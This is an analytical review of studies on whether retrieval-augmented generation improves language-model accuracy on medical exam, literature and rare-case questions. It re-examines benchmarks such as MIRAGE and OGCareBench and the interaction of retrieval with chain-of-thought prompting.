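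The introduced errors are also weaker evidence of distraction than they look. If Gemma could reliably answer 29% of the questions and picked answers at random for the rest, it would score about 46%, as it did. If a different prompt only caused it to pick those random answers again, about 170 answers would change from wrong to right and about 170 from right to wrong. The observed counts of 156 and 145 are no larger, so the passages may have changed only the random answers and not the reliable ones.

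### Five models and four document collections

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, ran a much broader comparison on five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. They searched 16.2 million PubMed abstracts, the 18 MedQA textbooks, and two collections of questions from the public, Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic, where doctors reply to patients. The search methods were BM25, an older form of word matching called TF-IDF, MedCPT embeddings, and a fusion of BM25 and MedCPT. Each model received the top five documents.

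Three of the ten question sets were multiple-choice. For the other seven, the researchers mainly used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. The table summarizes 20 comparisons with the no-retrieval baseline, one for each pairing of a model with a collection. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Questions | Comparisons below baseline | Average change in points | Range |
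|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 13 of 20 | −1.7 | −8.6 to +3.9 |
| MMLU, medical part | 17 of 20 | −2.1 | −9.7 to +1.0 |
| MedMCQA | 20 of 20 | −4.7 | −11.3 to −0.8 |
| Seven open-ended sets (ROUGE-L) | 4 of 20 | +0.3 | −0.25 to +1.18 |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe the overall result as small and inconsistent improvements, typically within 1 to 2 points. That description fits the results on open-ended questions, but retrieval usually lowered scores on multiple-choice questions. They also say the two large models stayed within 1 to 2 points of their baseline, but Llama 3.1 70B lost an average of 4.1 points with HealthCareMagic and 2.8 with the textbooks.

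Distraction explains these results better than the argument that retrieval fails because exams test reasoning. Thapa and colleagues classed more than nine-tenths of MedMCQA as recall, yet it lost the most, while MedQA, with its long patient stories, lost the least. A model that already knows a short factual answer has little to gain from five extra documents.

The largest gains came where the collection matched the questions. Experts write BioASQ questions from PubMed, and retrieving PubMed abstracts improved all five models by 2.3 to 7.1 ROUGE-L points on 80 of these questions.

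However, some of the baselines look wrong. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.8% on MedQA without retrieval, about 19 points more than Xiong and colleagues measured for the same model with chain-of-thought prompting. Qwen2.5-7B also beat the 72B version on MedQA. An inflated baseline would make retrieval look worse than it is. But the paper's breakdown by search method gives retrieval scores up to 3 points lower than its breakdown by collection, and those lower scores would make the losses larger. The direction of the multiple-choice results is more trustworthy than their exact size.

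Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested models on 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough information to answer. With BM25 retrieval, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 41% to 66% and the 8B version's from 41% to 58%, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 38% to 35%. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is how well models use evidence, though they acknowledge that they did not measure this directly. The two larger models are similar in size, so their different results suggest that size alone doesn't determine how well a model uses evidence.

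Nourbakhsh and colleagues then mixed in 20 unrelated documents, and every model scored lower than it had without retrieval, regardless of the search method. With BM25, Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 66% to 26%. They call the added documents a small amount of distracting context, but 20 random documents are far more noise than a working search engine should return.

### When more passages break the answer

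Rahat, Safowan and colleagues report an even steeper fall in *Noise, Distraction, and Mitigation*. They tested MMed-Llama-3-8B, a medical model, on 500 PubMedQA questions. Their paper's abstract says that retrieval cut accuracy from 68.8% to as low as 17.6%, but the 68.8% is the model's score when given the correct abstract for each question. The model scored 27.0% without any context and 42.6% with a single retrieved passage, so retrieving one passage helped considerably. Accuracy fell below the no-context level only with more passages, to 20.8% with five and 17.6% with eight.

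Much of that fall came from answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. With eight passages, 59.6% of the outputs did not contain a usable "yes", "no" or "maybe", compared with 26.2% without context. Among the parsable answers, accuracy was higher with eight passages (about 44%) than with none (about 37%). The model had mostly stopped following the instructions, which is a serious fault in a working system but a different one from answering wrongly because of a misleading passage.

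The search also could not find the best evidence, which was the paper each question was based on, because its 61,249 abstracts came from a part of PubMedQA that doesn't overlap with the test questions. When Rahat and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt and told the model to ignore distracting text, accuracy with five passages rose from 20.8% to 59.6%. They did not test the improved prompt without retrieval, so some of that gain may come from better formatting alone.

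### Better documents, larger models and better search

Proponents reply that these experiments tested retrieval under unfavorable conditions. Buskila's corpus held exam explanations. Tarabanis and colleagues searched cardiology guidelines and textbooks instead, and all 14 of their models improved. Buskila accepts that guidelines or textbooks closer to MedQA could have changed the result.

Retrieving authoritative text doesn't guarantee better answers, though. In *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 1,000 MedQA questions, with and without passages from the benchmark's own 18 textbooks. With retrieval, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 85.6% (p = 0.0002). OpenAI's o3-mini-high went from 78.2% to 76.5% and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 55.0% to 56.8%, but neither change was significant. DeepSeek-R1's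 median response time also fell with retrieval, from 26.5 to 12.5 seconds. The model may have reasoned for less time once it had passages to rely on, which could explain the lower score even if the passages were accurate.

Guidelines also have gaps. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, adding guideline passages slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma 27B, which sometimes declined to answer because the excerpts didn't cover the question. When the researchers excluded those questions, the passages raised Llama's scores on complex questions and lowered them on simple ones. This result only partly supports the proponents of retrieval, because clinicians will still ask questions that their guidelines don't cover.

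The objection that the models were too small is weaker. *RAG in the Wild* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues) found that retrieval mainly benefits smaller models on general questions, and the cardiology results show the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1, a large model, lost accuracy. Xiong and colleagues also recorded lower exam scores for GPT-4 with retrieval. However, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five models, all from 2024, and acknowledge that stronger proprietary models may use evidence better.

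A better defense of retrieval is that these studies used simple search. Neither Nourbakhsh and colleagues nor the DeepSeek study used a reranker, and in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) experts judged only about 22% of retrieved passages relevant, and even fewer for exam-style questions. Sultana and colleagues gained almost 5 points from the same 18 textbooks by rewriting queries and adding a reranker. But Xu and colleagues found that rerankers added little in general use, so a more elaborate search system doesn't guarantee a gain. The skeptics' practical point also still holds, because a clinic can download MedGemma in place of Gemma but has to build and test a good search system.

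### What word overlap can measure

ROUGE can give a low score to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference answer and a high score to a dangerous one that changes only the dose. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* raises this objection and also reports ratings from clinicians, who judged answers with retrieval more accurate and better overall than answers without it.

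The small ROUGE changes in the Nourbakhsh study are therefore poor evidence either way about whether retrieval made a medical difference. BioASQ's reference answers draw on PubMed, so a model can score higher by repeating phrases from PubMed abstracts without being more correct. METEOR, another overlap measure in the study, fell for Llama 3.1 70B with every collection, from an average of 18.9 to about 17.

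Human judgment doesn't always favor retrieval either. *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?* compared four open models on questions from the public about diseases such as diabetes. The models did better without retrieval, both on overlap scores and in qualitative assessments. Only 15% of the top five passages the system retrieved were relevant. The objection to ROUGE also doesn't apply to the multiple-choice losses, because those scores count correct options rather than shared words.

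## Whether retrieval adds to chain-of-thought prompting

Retrieval gives a model outside facts, while chain-of-thought prompting helps it recall facts and combine them. Adding retrieval to chain-of-thought prompting should therefore help if the two methods correct different errors, but it will add little if they mostly correct the same ones.

### The first test of all four combinations

Liévin and colleagues ran the first such test in 2022, using InstructGPT. They tried five chain-of-thought prompts and averaged the results.

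| Condition | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46.0% | 44.0% |
| Chain of thought | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Direct answer with retrieval | 47.3% | 46.7% |
| Chain of thought with retrieval | 46.4% | 42.5% |

On MedQA, retrieval raised the score by 1.3 points for direct answers, or about 17 questions, and by 0.3 points for chain-of-thought answers. Neither gain is strong evidence that retrieval helped, because a score near 50% on a test of this size has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

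The search used BM25 on Wikipedia articles split into overlapping 100-word passages. It also used the answer options, scoring a passage higher when an option matched its article's title.

Retrieval hurt Codex, a related OpenAI model trained on computer code, more. Its MedQA score with direct prompting stayed at 52.5%, but its score with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 52.9% to 47.2%. Codex often repeated itself when it reasoned without worked examples, so its reasoning may have been easy to disrupt.

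A doctor on the team also read 50 of InstructGPT's chains of reasoning, 34 of which ended in a wrong answer. Of those 34, 25 showed wrong or missing knowledge and 29 contained a faulty reasoning step, so at most five had a knowledge fault alone. Retrieval might have corrected more than five, because a missing fact can cause a faulty inference, but many of these answers probably needed more than a textbook passage.

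InstructGPT is now obsolete, and later models have done somewhat better with retrieval and chain-of-thought prompting together. In the i-MedRAG experiments of 2024, adding a single search to chain-of-thought prompting raised MedQA accuracy by just under 2 points for both models. *MRAG* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, given retrieved passages under both prompts, did better when it reasoned first than when it answered directly.

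### Overlapping gains in a small medical model

In 2026, Sultana and colleagues found a clearer overlap using Llama3-Med42-8B, a version of Llama 3 with medical training. They ran it on all 1,273 US MedQA test questions and used the benchmark's textbooks for retrieval. In the table, "plain" retrieval means an embedding search with the original question. "Full" retrieval adds a rewritten query, a reranker and a filter that first narrows the search to likely textbook sections.

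| Condition | Accuracy | Correct answers | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.5% | 707 | 95 s |
| Zero-shot, plain retrieval | 59.1% | 752 | 378 s |
| Zero-shot, full retrieval | 60.5% | 770 | 844 s |
| Chain of thought | 59.7% | 760 | 3,154 s |
| Chain of thought, plain retrieval | 57.1% | 727 | 4,027 s |
| Chain of thought, full retrieval | 60.3% | 768 | 4,392 s |

Full retrieval added 63 correct answers to the zero-shot score (p = 0.00027) but only 8 to the chain-of-thought score (p = 0.684). The zero-shot comparison used a medical embedding model, MedEmbed, and the chain-of-thought comparison used a general one, BGE. This difference hardly matters, since full retrieval with BGE also reached 766 correct answers in the zero-shot condition.

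With BGE in both conditions, retrieval alone added 59 correct answers and reasoning alone added 53. The combined system answered 768 questions correctly, fewer than the 819 (64.3%) it would have answered if these gains had added up. Sultana and colleagues suggest that a reasoning prompt already helps the model make good use of what it learned in training, so the retrieved passages help less.

Chain-of-thought prompting also added little once the model had full retrieval. It produced only two more correct answers and took about five times as long.

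Plain retrieval increased the number of correct answers by 45 with zero-shot prompting but reduced it by 33 with chain-of-thought prompting. Perhaps a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to build on a misleading passage. However, the reduction comes from a single run and would probably fall just short of statistical significance.

### Estimating the changes behind the net gain

A net gain of eight answers could mean that the passages changed few answers, or that they changed many and the corrections and new errors mostly cancelled out. Sultana and colleagues don't report how many answers changed in each direction, but these counts can be estimated from their p-values with McNemar's formula.

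| Condition | Net gain | Corrected errors (estimate) | Introduced errors (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63 | about 180 | 115 to 120 |
| Chain of thought | 8 | 150 to 195 | 145 to 190 |

The ranges allow for two common versions of the statistical test, one of which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Under either version, adding retrieval to chain-of-thought prompting changed whether the model was right on roughly 300 to 390 questions, at least about a quarter of the total. The retrieved passages may not have caused all of these changes, because any change to a prompt can alter some answers.

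The same estimates give a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +3.5 points for retrieval's effect under chain-of-thought prompting. Retrieval may therefore still help, although a gain of 5 points looks unlikely.

Two effects don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other isn't. Here the two gains differ by 4.3 points. If we treat them as independent, that is slightly more than two standard errors, which is moderate evidence that retrieval helped less when the model wrote out its reasoning.

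### What the retrieval steps cost

Sultana and colleagues also compared matching set-ups to estimate what each step contributed. The comparisons used zero-shot prompts on Llama3-Med42-8B and Gemma 3, a general model, except for the mixed-search comparison, which used only the Llama model.

| Added step | Average change in accuracy | Average change in run time |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking | +1.35 points | +107 s |
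| Query reformulation | +0.91 points | +451 s |
| Mixing BM25 with embedding search | −1.85 points | +3,080 s |

The gain from each step differed between models, which the averages don't show. Calculations from the paper's full list of results show that reranking raised Gemma's score by 2.3 points but the medical Llama's by only 0.4. Query reformulation raised the medical Llama's score by 1.4 points and Gemma's by 0.5. A step that helps one model may therefore do little for another.

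Mixed search did worst in its plainest form, with the medical Llama scoring 55.3%, slightly below its score without retrieval. This fits the poor results doctors found when they checked BM25 searches on patient stories. The long run time is probably due to the BM25 software used, since keyword search is normally fast.

The way the books were cut mattered more than any of these steps, since fixed-length passages had wiped out the gain in preliminary tests.

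Chain-of-thought accuracy rose from 57.1% with plain retrieval to 60.3% with full retrieval. Sultana and colleagues changed the query, the reranking and the section filter together between those two runs, so none of these comparisons explains the increase.

Retrieval was the faster way for this model to reach about 60%. On a single consumer graphics card, a zero-shot answer took 0.07 seconds, one with full retrieval 0.7 seconds, one with chain-of-thought 2.5 seconds and one with both 3.5 seconds. Chain-of-thought is slower because the model generates its reasoning one token at a time, whereas it can process the tokens of a retrieved passage in parallel. The timings exclude preparing and indexing the textbooks, which a clinic would have to repeat whenever it replaced them.

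### Choosing the winner on the test questions

Sultana and colleagues tried 20 retrieval set-ups with zero-shot prompts on the medical Llama. They picked the best one using the same 1,273 questions on which they reported its accuracy, so luck probably raised its score somewhat.

Luck doesn't explain the whole gain, however. All 16 set-ups that used embedding search alone beat the score without retrieval. They averaged 59.3%, a gain of 3.8 points, which is a fairer estimate than 4.95. The p-value also stays below 0.01 when multiplied by 20 to allow for the number of attempts. Gemma gained much less, averaging 0.7 points over 16 set-ups, four of which scored below its baseline.

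The selection also favors zero-shot prompting in the comparison with chain-of-thought prompting, because retrieval had 20 chances to produce a high zero-shot score but only two to produce a high chain-of-thought score. Another set-up might have improved the chain-of-thought score more.

### Models that reason by default

An 8-billion-parameter model that reasons only when asked is a poor guide to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Most medical retrieval studies leave out reasoning models. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, for example, compared five conventional instruction-tuned models.

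Retrieval gave DeepSeek R1 a small gain that was not significant in the cardiology study by Tarabanis and colleagues. In the MedQA comparison by He and colleagues, it scored 3.9 points lower with textbook passages than without them. The published p-value implies that adding the passages corrected roughly 35 errors and introduced roughly 75 among 1,000 questions.

Poor search doesn't obviously explain that loss. In a check of 50 questions, He and colleagues found that 82% of the retrieved passages were relevant and that the search had retrieved 88% of all relevant passages. Experts in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* judged only 22% of retrieved passages relevant, so He and colleagues may have used a looser standard. A passage can also be on the right topic without helping the model choose between four options.

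DeepSeek R1 responded faster with retrieval, which suggests that it reasoned for less time. The other two reasoning models responded more slowly with retrieval, and neither became significantly less accurate, which fits that explanation. However, the retrieval runs used a separate program, RAGFlow, to assemble the prompts, and this may have introduced other differences. He and colleagues logged the models' reasoning, so comparing its length with and without retrieved passages would test the explanation.

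Wind and colleagues included six reasoning models in their radiology study, one of which was GPT-5. The last two rows are averages calculated from the numbers of correct answers.

| Model | Zero-shot | Single search | Multi-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| o3 | 86% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (conventional) | 76% | 80% | 86% |
| Six reasoning models | 79.2% | 79.3% | 82.4% |
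| Nineteen other models | 63.4% | 65.5% | 72.3% |

A single search added almost nothing to the reasoning models' average score. The multi-step system added 3.2 points, compared with 8.9 for the other models. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are useful to compare because they share a parameter count and a base model. With the multi-step system, V3 overtook R1. But the test had only 104 questions, and none of the four named models' scores changed significantly between zero-shot prompting and the multi-step system.

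The reasoning models were also stronger to begin with, so the table can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of knowledge. Qwen 3-8B, the one small reasoning model in the group, rose from 66% to 73% with a single search and to 76% with the multi-step system. This suggests a reasoning model can still gain a good deal from retrieval when it lacks the facts.

### When the passage contains the answer

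In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, Nguyen, Ruan and Chen (2026) gave reasoning models much more useful text. They took questions from an exam review book and used the book's explanations as the corpus. Qwen3-8B scored 67% with no context, 84% with text retrieved by searching all 263 explanations, and 90% when given the correct explanation for each question (oracle retrieval).

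With the same search, accuracy rose from 54% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B, a conventional model of the same size. This gain was larger than Qwen's in percentage points, but the odds of a correct answer rose by similar factors, about 2.6 for Qwen and 2.7 for Llama. In this test, reasoning did not noticeably reduce the benefit of retrieval.

Nguyen and colleagues also reviewed 24 cases in which the larger Qwen3-32B answered correctly when given the explanation but wrongly when it depended on the search. The search had missed the key passage in 19 of them, and the model had misused related text from the search in only one. These reasoning models could evidently use a good passage, but an answer book is a far easier corpus to search than a textbook. The study tested retrieval from an ordinary anesthesia textbook only with Llama 3 8B, whose best score was 56.6%, up from 50.3%.

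A stronger model also gained from retrieval when the questions went beyond common medical knowledge. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 639 questions written from published reports of unusual patients and asked for free-text answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without retrieval and up to 82% with retrieved case reports.

GPT-5.2 also helped write the questions and graded the answers, although physicians agreed with 93% of a sample of its grades. A bigger limitation is that the corpus contained the report each question was based on. Lee and colleagues changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses, but they kept the answer the same. For a new case, there may be no report that contains the answer. Still, the result shows that retrieval can help even a highly capable model.

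### Searching in the middle of the reasoning

Most of these systems search once, before the model starts to reason. But a model may not know what to look up until it has worked out part of the problem, as the bladder cancer question in the i-MedRAG experiments showed.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, tested a system that searches for information while the model is reasoning. The model writes one step at a time, and after each step a small classifier examines how the model's internal numerical representation of that step changed from layer to layer. Zhao and colleagues had found that these changes were more erratic in steps with factual errors. If the classifier flags a step, the system searches for the step's important terms and has the model rewrite the step with the retrieved text.

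In Qwen2.5-7B's answers to MedMCQA questions, the classifier caught 86% of the steps with factual errors, but about half of the steps it flagged were correct. Even so, the system matched the accuracy of searching after every step while making 72% fewer searches. On MedMCQA, the system raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 57.0% with chain-of-thought prompting alone to 81.7%.

That gain of nearly 25 points is weak evidence about textbook retrieval. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, write the factual statements in the corpus separately for each benchmark, with steps to avoid giving away the answers. The smaller model could therefore draw on knowledge that GPT-5.1 had selected for these questions. The reduction in searches is more convincing, because all the methods compared used the same statements. Among public collections, StatPearls helped on 600 MedQA questions, but a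 general textbook corpus did not help on difficult cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

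## Which questions and which models gain

Retrieval can help a model answer a question only if the corpus contains the answer and the model doesn't already know it. How often both conditions hold varies between question sets, so the same system can look essential on one set and useless on another. The first large benchmark of medical retrieval shows this clearly, though not in its headline figure.

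### The MIRAGE benchmark

In 2024, Xiong and colleagues assembled MIRAGE (Medical Information Retrieval-Augmented Generation Evaluation), a benchmark of 7,663 questions. It combines three exam sets (MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU) with two sets about research papers (PubMedQA and BioASQ). To run it, they built MedRAG, a toolkit that lets researchers swap the corpus, the search method and the language model.

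The corpora were PubMed abstracts, StatPearls, the 18 textbooks, Wikipedia, and MedCorp, which combines the other four. The search methods were BM25 and three embedding models: Contriever, SPECTER (trained on scientific papers) and MedCPT. MedRAG can also merge their rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. In the main comparison, six models received 32 passages retrieved from MedCorp with all four search methods. The baseline was chain-of-thought prompting alone.

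The abstract reports that MedRAG raised accuracy "by up to 18%". This is the relative gain for GPT-3.5, whose average rose 10.9 percentage points, from 60.69% to 71.57%. The average gives each question set equal weight, although MedMCQA has 4,183 questions and PubMedQA has 500. If every question counts equally, GPT-3.5's gain falls from 10.9 points to 5.5, and GPT-4's from 6.5 to 0.4.

The weighting matters this much because nearly all the gain came from the two small literature sets. The changes below are averages in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

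| Model | Average without retrieval | Average with retrieval | Change on exam sets | Change on literature sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.4% | 80.0% | −2.2 | +19.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 71.6% | +2.3 | +23.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.4% | 69.5% | −0.7 | +21.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.2% | 53.4% | −1.8 | +10.5 |
| MEDITRON 70B (medical) | 57.0% | 60.2% | +1.4 | +5.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 52.4% | 52.9% | +0.1 | +1.2 |

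On MedQA, five of the six models scored lower with retrieval, including GPT-4, which fell from 83.97% to 82.80%. Most of these losses are small enough to be chance. GPT-4's loss on MedMCQA, from 69.88% to 66.65%, is less likely to be chance because it is about three standard errors.

On average across the five sets, retrieval also lifted GPT-3.5 and Mixtral to the level of GPT-4, as the abstract says. But on the exam sets, GPT-3.5 with retrieval averaged 66.7%, while GPT-4 without it averaged 81.1%.

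Llama 2, MEDITRON and PMC-LLaMA may have gained less only because their context windows were too short for all the passages. Thirty-two average MedCorp passages come to about 7,000 tokens, but Llama 2 and MEDITRON accept only 4,096 and PMC-LLaMA only 2,048. MIRAGE therefore doesn't reliably show whether weaker models benefit more from retrieval.

### Why questions about papers gain so much

A search can find the PubMed papers that the literature questions come from, but exam questions have no such source. PubMedQA's papers are especially easy to find because its questions are the papers' titles. Xiong and colleagues found that the search ranked the right abstract first for 79.6% of questions, and that abstract includes the paper's conclusion. According to *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, the many details in an exam patient's history can also mislead the search.

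Low starting scores also enlarge the gain on PubMedQA. GPT-4 scored 39.6% without retrieval, whereas always choosing the most common answer scores 55.2%, according to the original PubMedQA paper. GPT-4 may often have answered "maybe", which is a sensible reply to a question about a study it can't see. If so, some of its 31-point gain with retrieval could come from answering "yes" or "no" more often. BioASQ doesn't offer "maybe" as an answer, so it gives a more conservative estimate of the gain. GPT-4's score there rose from 84.3% to 92.6%, which removed about half of its errors.

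Xiong and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 with each corpus in turn. These are the results with all four search methods merged:

| Corpus | Three exam sets, average | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 36.0% | 74.3% |
| PubMed | 64.3% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Textbooks | 65.8% | 30.4% | 60.7% |
| StatPearls | 64.3% | 30.6% | 59.7% |
| Wikipedia | 64.2% | 31.0% | 72.0% |
| MedCorp (all four) | 66.7% | 67.4% | 90.3% |

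The model, questions and search methods stayed the same, so the corpus must explain the differences. Textbooks raised exam scores by 1.4 points but lowered BioASQ scores by almost 14. Perhaps GPT-3.5 treated research findings as false when the textbook passages didn't mention them. Combining the corpora avoided this problem and gave the best exam average.

The search method mattered most when there was a specific document to find. With MedCorp, GPT-3.5's scores across the search methods ranged from 64.1% to 67.4% on MedQA, but from 73.1% to 90.3% on BioASQ. SPECTER was the weakest method. It was trained to place related papers close together, which is a different task from matching a question to a paper.

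Later studies found a similar split with newer models. In *MRAG*, which searched PubMed and Wikipedia, GPT-4o rose from 57.2% to 78.3% on PubMedQA and from 86.5% to 89.3% on MedQA, but fell by about half a point on the other two exam sets. This is only a partial replication, because most of the scores for MEDITRON and PMC-LLaMA may not be new measurements. They match MIRAGE's to within about 0.1 points, despite a different corpus, search method and number of passages.

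*SEMA-RAG* reran MedRAG on five newer models but searched only textbooks and StatPearls. Without PubMed, the average gain on the literature sets was 1.5 points. Results on the exam sets ranged from a loss of 1.2 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 to a gain of 14.6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's gain is suspect because the model scored 58% without retrieval on the medical part of MMLU, below the 73% that the much older GPT-3.5 reached in MIRAGE.

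### How many passages, and in what order

Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 between 1 and 64 passages. On the exam sets, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages, k:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₂(k), for k up to 32

Each doubling therefore adds about the same number of points, b. Going from 16 passages to 32 helps about as much as going from one to two, but the model has to read 16 more passages. Beyond 32, accuracy could fall as irrelevant text accumulated. With eight passages or fewer, GPT-3.5 tended to do worse on the exams than with none. Experiments that supply only three or five passages, as some of the skeptics' did, may therefore understate how much retrieval can help. But Sultana and colleagues got a clear gain with six passages after reranking them.

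On PubMedQA, by contrast, one passage was enough for high accuracy. Adding more lowered accuracy because the search usually ranked the right abstract first, and the later passages added only noise.

The best number of passages to retrieve also depends on the model. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested 1 to 50 passages on multiple-choice questions, using BM25 to search PubMed. Llama 3.1 8B did best with five passages, while Mistral-7B got steadily worse after three. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 70B did best with 25 or more. A developer would have to tune the number again after changing the model.

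The order of the passages can also matter. In MIRAGE, GPT-3.5 was most accurate when the passage containing the answer was near the beginning or end of the retrieved text and least accurate when it was in the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". MIRAGE can't isolate the effect of order, because a passage's position depended on its search rank, and questions whose source ranks low may be harder for other reasons.

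Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by moving the same document to five different positions among 20. Their questions were general, not medical. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, but only 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Earlier work had found drops of more than 20 points with GPT-3.5. Reasoning models performed almost evenly across positions. Placing the best passage first is still an easy precaution with a small model, but it probably makes little difference with a current large one.

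### Rare cases that guidelines don't cover

PubMedQA tests whether a system can find a paper from its title. OGCareBench, the set of rare-case questions on which GPT-5.2 gained so much, is closer to a problem doctors face. Lee and colleagues built it in 2026 after interviewing ten physicians, some of whom consult published case reports when the guidelines don't cover a patient.

The corpus consists of 53,617 open-access case reports. The questions come from 1,500 reports sampled from the recent ones that few other papers had cited, on the reasoning that a much-cited case may already have entered a guideline. GPT-5.2 extracted the timeline of each case, the obstacle to standard care and the new step that the doctors took. Each question describes the case up to that step and asks what to do next. Eight physicians rated the questions and answers for realism and correctness, and the 639 that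 received one of the top two ratings remained in the set.

One question describes a woman with liver disease who is bleeding from swollen veins around the anus. A clot in the portal vein and fluid in the abdomen rule out two of the usual procedures. The answer marked correct is to puncture the vein directly through the greater sciatic foramen, an opening in the pelvis. A model is unlikely to have learned this approach from standard textbooks, but one report in the corpus describes it.

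The table shows seven of the nine models. BGE-large, a general embedding model, retrieved the reports and was the best of the 15 search methods tested.

| Model | No retrieval | One report | Three reports | Correct report supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6% | 71.8% | 74.3% | 86.5% |
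| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9% | 69.2% | 69.5% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3-Med42 70B (medical) | 42.1% | 63.4% | 59.2% | 78.1% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B (medical) | 37.6% | 63.1% | 47.6% | 76.1% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 37.1% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 78.7% |

Every model, including the strongest, gained about 20 to 26 points from a single report. GPT-5.2 reached its best score, 82.2%, with five reports. Two of the medical models got worse with three reports, probably because they accept only about 8,000 tokens and an average report takes up 2,730. MedGemma accepts far more text, but its score also fell, to 59.8%, with five reports.

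More elaborate searching didn't guarantee better results. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini built for multi-step research scored 53.5% with access to both the corpus and the web. The ordinary o4-mini scored 51.8% without retrieval and 77.8% with three retrieved reports.

Even with the correct report in the prompt, GPT-5.2 got about one question in ten wrong. More than 40% of those errors came from answering a somewhat different question. In one published example, the expected answer was to arrange emergency angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The grader rejected an answer that recommended angiography and then blocking the bleeding vessel. Many doctors would probably accept that answer, so the scores may understate how well models use a good report.

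### Predicting the size of the gain

The OGCareBench results allow a rough test of the idea that retrieval helps when the corpus has the answer and the model doesn't. Let r be the share of questions for which the search finds the right document, c the model's accuracy when it has that document, and b its accuracy from its own knowledge. If a wrong document does no harm, then

gain ≈ r × (c − b)

BGE-large ranked the correct report first for 64.3% of questions. For GPT-5.2, the formula predicts a gain of 0.643 × (89.8 − 56.0) = 21.7 points from one report, and the actual gain was 20.8. The prediction is within about 2 points for all nine models. Finding the right report therefore seems to account for nearly all of the improvement, and a wrong report did little net harm.

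Wrong documents aren't always harmless, as the textbook results on BioASQ show. If h is the accuracy lost when the search misses, the formula becomes

gain ≈ r × (c − b) − (1 − r) × h

In a hypothetical exam, a strong model scores 84% without retrieval. The search finds a decisive passage for 20% of questions, which raises accuracy on those questions to 95%. On the rest, the retrieved passages lower accuracy by 3 points. The net effect is 0.2 × 11 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.2 points. Under the same conditions, a model that starts at 50% and reaches 80% with a decisive passage would gain 3.6 points. This could explain why strong models often gain little on exams, and why the weakest models gained the most on the cardiology board questions.

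It also explains why a model's strength alone doesn't determine how much it gains from retrieval. A stronger model has more stored knowledge, which raises b, but it also uses retrieved text better, which raises c. On questions about obscure facts, the increase in c may have the larger effect. *MRAG* compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on MedQA and PubMedQA and found that the benefit of retrieval grew slightly with size.

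Patient records are a clear example of information no model can know from training. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) tested 1,000 questions about such records. The model answered 63.4% of questions correctly when the search placed the right passage in the top ten, and 25.9% when it didn't. Part of that difference may arise because questions with easily found passages are also easier to answer. Even with the right passage in the top ten, the model got 222 of 606 questions wrong.

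Recent changes in medicine are another likely gap. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were less accurate on newer guidelines than on older ones. The decline was gradual, with no sudden drop at the end of the training data, perhaps because fewer texts discuss recent guidelines. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will be accurate on everything published before its cutoff date.

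*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested retrieval on 512 questions about medical knowledge that had changed. Adding the top PubMed search result raised five models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, by 3 to 16 points. None scored above 42.2, however, so a single abstract was not enough to bring them up to date.

### Results that don't fit

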